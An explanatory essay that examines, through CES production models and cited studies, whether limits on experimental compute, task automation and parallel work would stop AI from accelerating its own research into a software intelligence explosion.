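Davidson argues from history in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that near-frontier experiments have not been the bottleneck on algorithmic progress. Over ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computation, so the world could run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments. If they had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson holds that it did not.

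If, for example, the compute used in the largest runs grew 4.5-fold a year and the supply of compute grew threefold, the number of near-frontier experiments would fall almost 60-fold in ten years. If researchers and experiments started out equal, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of σ = 0.5, the pace of progress would then fall at least 29-fold, no matter how many researchers joined.

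That calculation depends on how plentiful experiments were relative to researchers in 2015. If there were more than enough, their number could have fallen for years before it began to limit progress. The record is therefore evidence against near-frontier experiments having been the bottleneck throughout the decade, but they could have become one recently.

The scale-dependence results also mean that measured progress can continue after discovery has stopped. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger models with the same design. The models' efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but does not rise when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Steady progress in the usual statistics is therefore weak evidence that researchers kept finding improvements at the same rate.

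### Better judgement in place of compute

Researchers can also save compute by choosing more informative experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems do this on eight unpublished research tasks, such as selecting training data and training small language models. The system under test, called the Researcher, proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second system, the same in every test, writes and runs the code. This separates judgement about experiments from programming skill. The experiments run one at a time on a single H100, and the Researcher has 40 hours of chip time to use within a limit of 120 hours.

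Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best attempt served as the standard. A system's compute multiplier is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the system needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the system needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six attempts per task. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. Their final scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. The two trends can differ because scores usually rise slowly late in an attempt, so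 a small lead in score can correspond to many hours of chip time.

In a CES function, the multiplier scales the efficiency of experimental compute, so it raises the ceiling on research progress without changing the elasticity of substitution, σ. Because the experiments ran one after another, a multiplier of 2 means half the time on the same chip, which does not show that the Researcher could finish in the original time with half as many chips.

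Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether a model needs fewer experiments if it thinks for longer. They made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished sooner. Its multiplier rose 1.38-fold, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. The extra thinking cost roughly $140 per attempt and would save about $28 of a $100 chip budget. If the same thinking guided experiments on 1,000 chips, it would save about $28,000. Better judgement therefore saves more money on larger experiments, provided that it works as well there.

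A researcher who can predict an experiment's result does not need to run it. In one test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave a baseline, and random variation set a limit on accuracy. The best model closed half the gap between the two. On the current trend, future models would close 90 per cent of that gap by October 2030.

The tasks are easier to judge than much real research because they have clear, quick scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 final model submissions examined contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts'. Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts, so a comparison at equal cost might favour it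 more.

TasteVal also leaves open whether findings from small experiments hold at larger scale. Forty hours on an H100 allow at most about 1.4 × 10^20 operations. If s is one and research compute stays fixed while the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, a 2.3-fold multiplier makes up for less than seven months of growth. A multiplier that kept doubling every three months would more than keep pace, but only if it also applied to large experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn assume that the multiplier's growth rate carries over when they put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI progress. The probability that better research judgement alone causes accelerating progress then rises from 51 to 88 per cent.

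### Measuring how large a trial must be

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. This would measure how far research labour can substitute for compute. They also suggest testing how well algorithms that work in small runs carry over to large ones, but note that few organisations can afford such tests at the scale of the largest models.

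A developer could estimate s at smaller sizes. It would test the same 30 proposed changes at a range of sizes up to a target of 10^20 operations, then find the smallest trial size that identified changes worth, say, 90 per cent of the available gain. It would have to test all 30 at the target size, because some that looked useless in small trials might prove valuable there. It would then repeat the process with a target of 10^22 operations. The value of s would be zero if the same trial size still sufficed, and one if the trial had to be 100 times as large. Thirty runs at the larger target would take about half of Chinchilla's training compute. Applying the result to the largest models would require assuming that s stays the same.

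## How fast research could go with unlimited researchers and fixed compute

Suppose an AI laboratory could have as many AI researchers as it wanted, of any skill and speed, but no new chips. In the CES function, K now stands for experimental compute, L for research labour and Y for the pace of software progress, and each equals 1 today. If σ is below one, Y has a ceiling, the fastest pace possible on today's chips. If that ceiling were five, the laboratory would keep improving its models at up to five times today's pace until new ideas became harder to find.

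The supply of AI researchers is limited because they run on chips too. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips gets more AI researchers mainly by finding algorithms that let each one run on less compute. Those researchers can then find still better algorithms, which is the loop behind a software intelligence explosion. The ceiling on research speed at fixed compute limits how much extra researchers could speed up that loop.

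### The case for a low ceiling

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research would soon stall. Epoch AI had earlier judged such an acceleration about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But researchers also need data from experiments, which require compute. If the two inputs are complements, the acceleration lasts only until compute for experiments runs short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) for AI research, so it borrowed one from American manufacturing. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) put σ between labour and capital there at about 0.7. Epoch AI wrote that, at this value, an acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

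Davidson's 2025 Forethought essay on compute bottlenecks tries to reconstruct this argument. With equal weights on compute and labour, Davidson finds that research could go at most about six times as fast as today. He rounds ρ to −0.4 to get this figure. A σ of exactly 0.7 gives ρ = −0.43 and a maximum of five times today's speed. The table shows the speed of research for several values of σ.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
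|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

The manufacturing figure has changed. Oberfield and Raval built it up from census records of individual factories, comparing those in places with different wages. When wages rise, each factory replaces some workers with machines, and factories that already rely on machines gain customers from those that rely on workers. The published version of their paper, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), puts σ at 0.3 to 0.5 within a factory and 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. The manufacturing range would let research go at most two to five times as fast. However, two other studies they list put σ for manufacturing at 0.78 and 0.80, which would raise that limit to 12 to 16 times.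 Two more, on capital and labour in general, put σ above one, where there is no limit.

Epoch AI also noted that, among the kinds of software it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but as Epoch AI acknowledged, it doesn't show whether they are complements to researchers' effort. Epoch AI also pointed out that programmers have automated much of their own work, first with software libraries and then with language models, yet science has not sped up dramatically. This is evidence about how the tasks within research depend on one another, and only indirectly about σ between researchers and experiments. Epoch AI concluded that an explosion driven by software was unlikely, but did not rule out that AI research might be an unusual field with a σ of one or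 more.

### When progress would accelerate

A ceiling on speed doesn't by itself show whether progress accelerates. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the conditions from an equation for the quality of algorithms, A:

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

The left side is the rate at which A improves, and θ is a constant. F is the CES function, which combines experimental compute and research labour into research effort. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. Once AI can fully replace human researchers, labour is

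L = H + A K_inf/c

where H is the human staff, K_inf is the compute available for running AI researchers, and c is the compute that one of them needed at the starting level of A. Doubling A therefore doubles the number of AI researchers on the same chips.

The last column of the table gives an example for when AI does nearly all the research, with φ = 0.7, λ = 0.8 and equal weights.

| σ | Condition for accelerating progress | Time for each doubling of A, relative to the previous one |
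|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 1.23 in the long run |
| 1 | φ + (1 − a)λ > 1 | 0.93 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 0.71 in the long run |

With σ below one, fixed compute caps research effort. Once effort nears that cap, extra AI researchers add almost nothing, and progress can accelerate only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

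At σ = 1, research effort has no ceiling, but it grows less than proportionally with labour. Doubling A doubles the number of researchers and raises effort by a factor of 2^(1 − a), or 1.41 with equal weights. Progress accelerates if that gain, after the losses from working in parallel, outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. When σ is above 1, abundant labour eventually accounts for almost all research effort, and effort grows in proportion to it. The weight on compute then drops out of the condition for acceleration, which becomes φ + λ > 1 and is easiest to meet. Whitfill and Wu cite a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues that found this condition may hold, though the evidence is mixed.

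These conditions describe the eventual outcome, but growth can accelerate for a long time first even if σ is below one. The growth rate of A rises as long as φ plus λ times labour's current share of the credit exceeds one. That share starts at a half in the example and falls as labour becomes abundant. The acceleration ends when labour has grown 3.3-fold at σ = 0.7, and 13-fold at σ = 0.83. The first figure is consistent with Epoch AI's remark about less than a tenfold improvement. But if ideas get harder to find more slowly, with φ = 0.9, the acceleration lasts until labour has grown 94-fold at σ = 0.7 and 17,000-fold at σ = 0.83. An estimate of σ alone is therefore not enough to predict when an explosion would end.

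### Ideas that make experiments cheaper

A CES function describes how much research a laboratory gets from its compute and labour at one moment, and leaves out the ideas that accumulate from year to year. The equation for A includes those ideas as better algorithms, which increase the number of researchers but don't change the value of experimental compute.

Davidson objects that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips, so both inputs grow. If the efficiency of experimental compute rises in full proportion to A, the ratio of the two inputs stabilizes and research effort grows in proportion to A whatever σ is. The condition for acceleration then becomes φ + λ > 1 even when σ is far below one, and the ceiling disappears if the objection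 holds in full.

It probably doesn't hold in full. Better algorithms also make the laboratory's best models more capable, and findings from experiments at last year's level of capability may not carry over to them. Let s again measure how fast the compute for a reliable trial must grow with the largest models, and assume that the same rule holds when better algorithms, instead of more chips, make those models stronger. The number of reliable trials then grows as A^(1 − s), and for σ below one the condition becomes

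φ + (1 − s)λ > 1

With φ = 0.7 and λ = 0.8, acceleration requires s below about 0.63. The rough estimate of 0.6 from past innovations is just under that limit, but its range of 0.4 to 0.8 includes values well above and below the limit. When σ is below one, the long-run outcome therefore depends more on how well small experiments predict large ones than on the exact value of σ.

### How far manufacturing is a guide to AI research

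Davidson's other replies are about whether economists' estimates of σ apply to AI research at all. Davidson reports that these estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the ceiling on research speed between about two and 100 times the current speed.

One reply is that σ tends to be higher over longer periods. Davidson cites an explanation from the economist Charles Jones (2003), who suggested that firms can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first but later invent production methods that suit the new mix. Over the long run, output then behaves as if σ were one. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks instead of decades. Oberfield and Raval's results support part of this, since σ lies between their main estimate and one when they allow the available technology to shift in response to prices. But their main estimate already covers factories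 opening and closing, so it isn't a short-run figure. An AI laboratory may also need experiments to find out which new research methods work, so faster thinking alone may not shorten the adjustment much.

Davidson credits the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with an extreme example, in which AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. With enough of them, thinking could replace experimental compute entirely, so σ must eventually reach at least one as researchers are added. In a laboratory with fixed chips, though, that thinking would run on the same chips and use far more compute than the experiment it replaced.

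Davidson also points out that the estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust a ceiling of five, but not to expect a higher one, since σ could just as well fall when the ratio becomes extreme.

The economic estimates are also about adding workers, not making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, which is more than the ceiling for unlimited labour at σ = 0.7. If that is about right, the ceiling must be too low, though σ could still be correct because better judgement about experiments raises the ceiling directly. Eight guesses are weak evidence,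 but manufacturing data could not have captured this effect.

Finally, a laboratory has several routes to better AI. It might extrapolate from small experiments, design experiments more cleverly, generate better training data, or improve the software that lets a finished model use tools and check its work. Davidson argues that a shortage of compute blocks progress only if it blocks every route, because the laboratory can move its researchers to wherever they are most useful. Oberfield and Raval cite a precise economic version of this idea, Hendrik Houthakker's 1955 result that an economy can behave as if σ were one even though every firm in it uses its inputs in fixed proportions. This can happen because firms that use a lot of an input expand when it becomes abundant.

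But the result depends on how firms differ. In American manufacturing, shifts between factories account for only about a third of all substitution and raise the elasticity of substitution (σ) from around 0.4 to around 0.6. AI research might offer a wider choice of methods, but nobody has measured how much each method could contribute before its improvements ran out.

### Davidson's range and probability

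Davidson's preferred range for ρ is −0.2 to 0, which corresponds to σ between about 0.83 and 1. The range comes mainly from a judgement about the ceiling, meaning the most that unlimited researchers could speed up research with compute fixed. After talking to AI researchers about what a laboratory could do with abundant labour, Davidson found a ceiling below tenfold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible, and derived σ from that judgement. A sceptic who thinks the ceiling is only fivefold can reject the range without contradicting any data, and Davidson acknowledges that option.

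Within the range, Davidson holds that σ makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. It seems to matter sooner in the first table, where a thousand times the labour makes research 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but only ten times as fast at σ = 0.83. Fixed compute would not stop an explosion early on in either case, but research at σ = 0.83 would already be about two thirds slower than at σ = 1.

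Davidson puts the probability of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10 to 40 per cent. An explosion here means that effective training compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, rises at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. That is ten and a half years of progress if software normally improves threefold a year, or five years at the tenfold annual improvement that Epoch AI's 2026 review estimates.

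| Normal software progress | Average speed needed | Labour needed at σ = 0.7 | At σ = 0.83 | At σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 10.5 times | no amount is enough | about 1,000 times | 110 times |
| 10-fold a year | 5 times | about the ceiling | 54 times | 25 times |

These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the true requirements are higher. On these figures, the two sides can disagree about σ by little more than a tenth and still reach opposite conclusions about an explosion of this size. The estimate of how fast software already improves matters about as much as σ.

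In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden later put a probability of about 60 per cent on a software intelligence explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress. If normal progress is slow, this threshold is easier to reach than 100,000-fold in a year, so the higher probability does not necessarily mean that Davidson had become more confident about σ.

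### Whether today's inputs are in balance

Greenblatt raised a different objection in reply to the essay. Setting K and L to 1 and giving them equal weights assumes that compute and labour matter equally today. A company with today's chips and a single slow researcher could make the same assumption. It would conclude that billions of superhuman colleagues could speed it up only a few times, although real companies with ordinary staff already exceed its speed by much more than that.

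Greenblatt also considers a laboratory with a hundredth of today's compute, roughly what companies had three or four years earlier. For simplicity, the example assumes the same staff as now. If σ is 0.7 and the inputs are in balance today, compute was the bottleneck then. The earlier laboratory would have worked at 3.7 per cent of today's speed, and unlimited researchers would have raised that only to 5 per cent. Greenblatt thinks more labour would obviously have brought serious returns at the time. If so, the inputs may have been closer to balance then, and today's laboratories may have more compute than their researchers can use well.

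If the earlier laboratory was in balance, a hundredfold increase in compute with staff unchanged makes research 3.7 times as fast. It also raises the ceiling from five to about 500 times the earlier speed. Unlimited researchers could therefore speed up today's research about 135-fold, with the same σ as before. If staff had also grown tenfold, the possible speed-up would be about 21-fold.

Davidson replied that companies pay very high salaries and also want more compute, so neither input can be close to useless at the margin. This rules out an extreme imbalance between the two but still allows a wide range. In a company that minimises costs, the weight on compute equals compute's share of the research budget. The table shows how the ceiling depends on this weight. A weight of 0.87 matches OpenAI's reported salaries for 2024 and Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of OpenAI's experiments, and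 0.3 is close to one reader's guess about the returns to staff and chips at Anthropic.

| σ | Ceiling if compute's weight is 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 17 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 0.83 | 410 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 0.91 | 170,000 | 1,024 | 4.0 |
| 1 | none | none | none |

If compute's share of spending accurately reflects its marginal contribution to research, the ceiling is far lower than even Epoch AI's argument implies, and Davidson's preferred range would include ceilings as low as twice the current speed. If researchers contribute more at the margin than their share of spending suggests, the ceiling could be hundreds of times the current speed. So Greenblatt is right that the starting point matters as much as σ, but correcting it doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for an intelligence explosion.

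Greenblatt's second argument uses a longer period, about 13 years, over which he estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude and research labour by three or four. If the two inputs had started out equally important, then at σ = 0.7 their relative importance would have shifted to about 99 per cent for labour and 1 per cent for compute. Companies should then have stopped wanting more chips, but they want them more than ever, which is hard to reconcile with a low σ between labour and total compute. Davidson accepted this argument and became more confident that σ is above 0.83 in the simple version of the model.

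The argument is weaker if the input is near-frontier experiments, whose number has not grown by orders of magnitude. Davidson guesses that research labour, adjusted for duplicated work and the lower quality of later hires, has grown about tenfold. At σ = 0.7, that would cut labour's share of the credit from a half to about 27 per cent. More researchers would still help, and companies would have to keep buying chips just to run the same number of experiments. With experiments as the input, a low σ fits the past decade reasonably well.

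Greenblatt's last example is a company with OpenAI's resources, staffed by aliens who think a tenth as fast as people and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If that company would make progress ten times more slowly, it would be a strange coincidence for gains from better staff to run out just at the human level. A CES function allows some asymmetry. At σ = 0.7, with equal weights, a tenth of the labour makes research 4.2 times slower, while ten times the labour makes it only 2.4 times faster. But a tenfold cut in labour can't cause a tenfold slowdown unless compute has no weight. Anyone who shares Greenblatt's intuition about the aliens therefore has to reject the ceiling of five or accept that slower thinking and lower skill together are equivalent to losing much more than 90 per cent of the labour.

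### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined that each person at an AI company gained 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour. They first considered one of their own past projects, then how quickly three, ten and 30 years of ordinary progress would pass. They estimated that AI progress might be two to 20 times as fast, and stressed their uncertainty.

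Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so more labour would not speed up research enormously. They expected larger gains for small experiments, where writing the code takes most of the time, than for large ones. They disagreed about how much better experimental design would help. One thought that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much anyone could improve. Another suspected that a few experiments account for most of the value, so choosing them better could help greatly. Some work, such as adapting a finished model to a particular task, needed so little compute that more labour could expand it at once.

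With equal weights, a 900-fold increase in labour makes research twice as fast at σ = 0.5, 4.5 times as fast at 0.7, ten times at 0.83 and 30 times at 1. The interviewees' answers therefore correspond to σ between 0.5 and about 0.93, if 900 times the labour is worth 900 times as much. But if λ is 0.8 because the copies duplicate one another's work, σ = 1 gives a speed-up of 15. That is well inside the interviewees' range, so their answers don't rule out σ = 1.

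The scenario also didn't hold compute fixed, since the company's compute kept growing at its recent rate and the company had enough extra to run all the AI copies. The five interviewees came from Forethought's professional networks and probably expected faster progress than most researchers do. Even so, all five described a speed-up much smaller than 900-fold, for the same reason Epoch AI gives.

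### What AI companies have seen so far

AI systems now do enough research work that companies check their own records for a speed-up. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved.

This is evidence that automating some components is not enough to speed up research as a whole. But the bottleneck may have been human direction rather than compute. That limit would disappear if AI took over the work of directing research too, a case covered by the models of partial automation in the next section. A company's own record also differs from the thought experiment because the company's compute isn't held fixed.

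Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran without people.

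The two statements are compatible. AI can do a large part of the work behind each new model while progress stays on its old trend, because later improvements take more work than earlier ones. Releases can also become more frequent because developers divide the same progress into smaller steps. Another possibility is that AI's contribution grew quickly after the October assessment. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, and neither gives the two figures needed to estimate σ, which are how much effective research labour had grown and how much faster research went at a given level of compute.

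Even with those figures, a modest increase in labour would reveal little about σ. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling research labour makes research 1.33 times as fast at σ = 0.5, 1.38 times at 0.7 and 1.41 times at 1. No company can measure its research speed precisely enough to distinguish these. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a larger change, with engineers shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If research labour had also grown eightfold, research would be 1.8, 2.3 or 2.8 times as fast at the same values of σ. Those speeds might be far enough apart to distinguish, but the increase in code does not necessarily mean that research labour grew as much.

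## Limits that remain when AI does the research

AI can multiply research labour a thousandfold only if an AI researcher can do everything a human one does. So far, companies have automated research piece by piece. A system may write and debug an experiment in minutes, while a person still has to judge whether it was worth running. The pace of research then depends on the work left to people, and on how many AI researchers can work on a problem at once without repeating one another.

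### Research as a set of tasks

Economists often describe partial automation by dividing work into tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) treats AI as a continuation of the automation that began with textile looms and steam engines and may one day extend to researchers' work. The paper draws on William Baumol's insight that growth may be limited more by what is essential but hard to improve than by what an economy does well. If research tasks are complements, the tasks AI cannot do eventually determine the pace of research.

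Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the world economy, gives an example in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.67 (ρ = −0.5). If a third of the tasks receive unlimited labour and the rest receive the same as before, output rises to only 2.25 times its original level. If the people who used to do that third also move to the remaining tasks, output rises to about 3.4 times its original level.

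In general, if AI can do a share m of the tasks and people concentrate on the rest, research effort can rise at most by a factor of

1/(1 − m)^(1/(1 − σ))

When AI does half the tasks, this ceiling is 2 at σ = 0, 5.9 at σ = 0.61 and 59 at σ = 0.83. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) uses a similar framework for research in general. The gain from AI depends on what share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

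### More tasks and more work per chip

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, applies the task model to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Most earlier models add AI and human researchers together, so enough weak researchers can match any strong one. Tadepalli points out that in these models, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

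The task model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, m. Efficiency is the amount of research work that AI delivers per unit of inference compute. If H is the human staff and X is the AI labour that a fixed stock of chips supplies, measured in human researchers, the most research effort a company can get is

R = [m^(1/σ) X^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − m)^(1/σ) H^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

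This is a CES function whose weights shift towards AI as it learns more tasks. It applies until m reaches X/(H + X). Beyond that point, AI labour is spread too thinly, so people return to some of the automated tasks and R equals H + X. The table shows research effort relative to the human staff alone, at σ = 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the human staff | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
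|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half of the research tasks, a hundredfold increase in its labour raises research effort only from 4.3 to 5.8. If AI labour is ten times the human staff and AI can already do 90 per cent of the tasks, learning nearly all the rest adds nothing, because total labour is still only 11 times the human staff.

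For long-run growth, Tadepalli uses the same form of equation as Whitfill and Wu, dA/dt = θA^φR^λ, with A now the general level of AI technology. Suppose that efficiency grows as A^η and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ). With chips and human staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating if and only if both of these conditions hold:

φ + λη > 1 (efficiency)

φ + λμ/(1 − σ) > 1 (capability)

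The proof uses two upper limits on research effort. One is total labour, which in the long run grows as A^η. The other is the ceiling set by human-only tasks, which grows as A^(μ/(1 − σ)). Effort eventually grows at the slower of these two rates. The two kinds of progress are therefore perfect complements in the long run, even though the elasticity of substitution between individual tasks, σ, is well above zero.

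In the model, some tasks always remain for people, but acceleration continues if the share of these tasks shrinks fast enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an economy with several research sectors. In its model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough.

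### Estimating the two returns

Technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η or μ alone. Tadepalli instead estimates a return for each kind of progress, defined as the number of times efficiency, or the human-task ceiling, doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A return above one satisfies the corresponding condition. If technology and research inputs have both grown steadily, the return is the logarithmic growth rate of technology divided by that of research inputs.

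The baseline for research inputs is the growth in staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency estimate pools four measurements, which disagree widely. The last column shows the return each measurement would give alone.

| Evidence on efficiency | Gain per year | Weight | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
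| Compute for training language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute for training vision models | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language-model innovations that help equally at every scale | 1.09-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 2.5-fold | – | 1.07 |

The measurement in the first row is closest to what the model requires, because AI systems doing research use inference compute, but it covers few AI models over a short period. The low figure in the fourth row comes from Gundlach and colleagues' work on scale-dependent progress and excludes the gains from the Transformer, which grew with model size.

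The capability estimate starts from time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The longest horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to training compute, which the model behind the estimate holds fixed.

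To convert horizons into a share of research, we need to know how much work lies in tasks of each length. Tadepalli assumes that, above four hours, the share of working time in tasks longer than T falls as T^(−1.31). Under this assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that remains for people. Software progress alone divides the share of work that only people can do by about 3.2 each year. At σ = 0.61, this raises the ceiling on research almost 20-fold a year, which gives a capability return of 3.45.

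The exponent of 1.31 is much less certain than its distance from one suggests. It comes from 15 software and research tasks that took people between four and 18.5 hours, all with clear goals and automatic scoring. Research also includes months-long projects whose success is hard to judge, and these may not follow the same curve.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values. The efficiency return exceeded one in 56 per cent of them, the capability return in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 per cent. The 49 per cent depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence so, as Tadepalli stresses, it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

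The model also leaves out experimental compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop the acceleration. Counting experimental compute alongside staff raises the estimated growth of research inputs from 0.86 to 1.15 on the logarithmic scale, which lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80, below the threshold. Tadepalli uses the higher growth rate only as the upper end of a range.

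### Where the elasticity of 0.61 comes from

No one has estimated σ between the tasks of AI research. Tadepalli takes the baseline of 0.61 from *GATE*, which uses it for tasks across the whole economy. Epoch AI derived that value from the same range for capital and labour that Davidson cited, 0.45 to 0.87. It converted both ends of the range to ρ and rounded their average to −0.65. The average is closer to −0.69, but that gives nearly the same σ, 0.59.

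That range comes from Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020). Their paper, *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, analysed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that the estimates differed mainly because of how each study modelled technological change. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, collected 3,186 estimates and found a much lower value. Correcting for publication bias and two choices of method reduced the average from 0.9 to 0.3.

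An elasticity between American machines and workers is thus being used as the elasticity between tasks in AI research, though the two could easily differ. Epoch AI set the upper limit of *GATE*'s range, 0.83, below one to ensure that tasks would be complements, not because of evidence that they are. Tadepalli keeps that upper limit but extends the lower one from 0.17 to zero, the Leontief case.

Despite this weak basis, σ accounts for only about 2 per cent of the uncertainty over whether progress accelerates, compared with 45 per cent for the rate of efficiency progress. σ affects only the capability condition, which usually holds regardless of its value. With the other inputs at their baselines, the capability return is 1.9 at σ = 0.3 and still 1.35 at σ = 0.

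The result depends on the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinking towards zero. If 5 per cent of tasks stay out of AI's reach, research effort can rise to at most 20 times the human staff's own effort at σ = 0, about 2,200 times at σ = 0.61 and about 45 million times at σ = 0.83. In that case σ largely determines how far an acceleration can go, though it is little help in predicting whether one begins.

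### The limit on working in parallel

Adding AI researchers may also stop helping because they can't divide the work. A factory owner who doubles every input can always make twice as many goods, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced little more than one team would have. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from this difference.

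Standard models allow for duplicated work through λ. With λ = 0.8, each doubling of research effort makes progress 1.74 times as fast, however large the effort already is. Trammell considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Trammell therefore makes effective research the lesser of two quantities:

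effective research = min(research inputs, parallelisation technology)

Parallelisation technology is anything that lets researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work, such as an accurate simulator or software for managing teams of AI agents. The formula is a Leontief function, in which the scarcer input alone determines the result, so adding researchers has no effect once this technology is the scarcer input.

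AI research takes sequential time because some steps within an experiment must wait for earlier ones, as training steps do, and some experiments must wait for the results of others. If an improvement needs five successive rounds of experiments that each take a week, it takes five weeks whether there are ten researchers or ten million. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment.

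The other reason is that researchers have to coordinate by avoiding overlapping plans, learning from one another's results and agreeing on what to work on next. AIs doing research may find this easier than people do, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read one another's experiment logs. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together, after which a growing population of AIs could still reach the limit.

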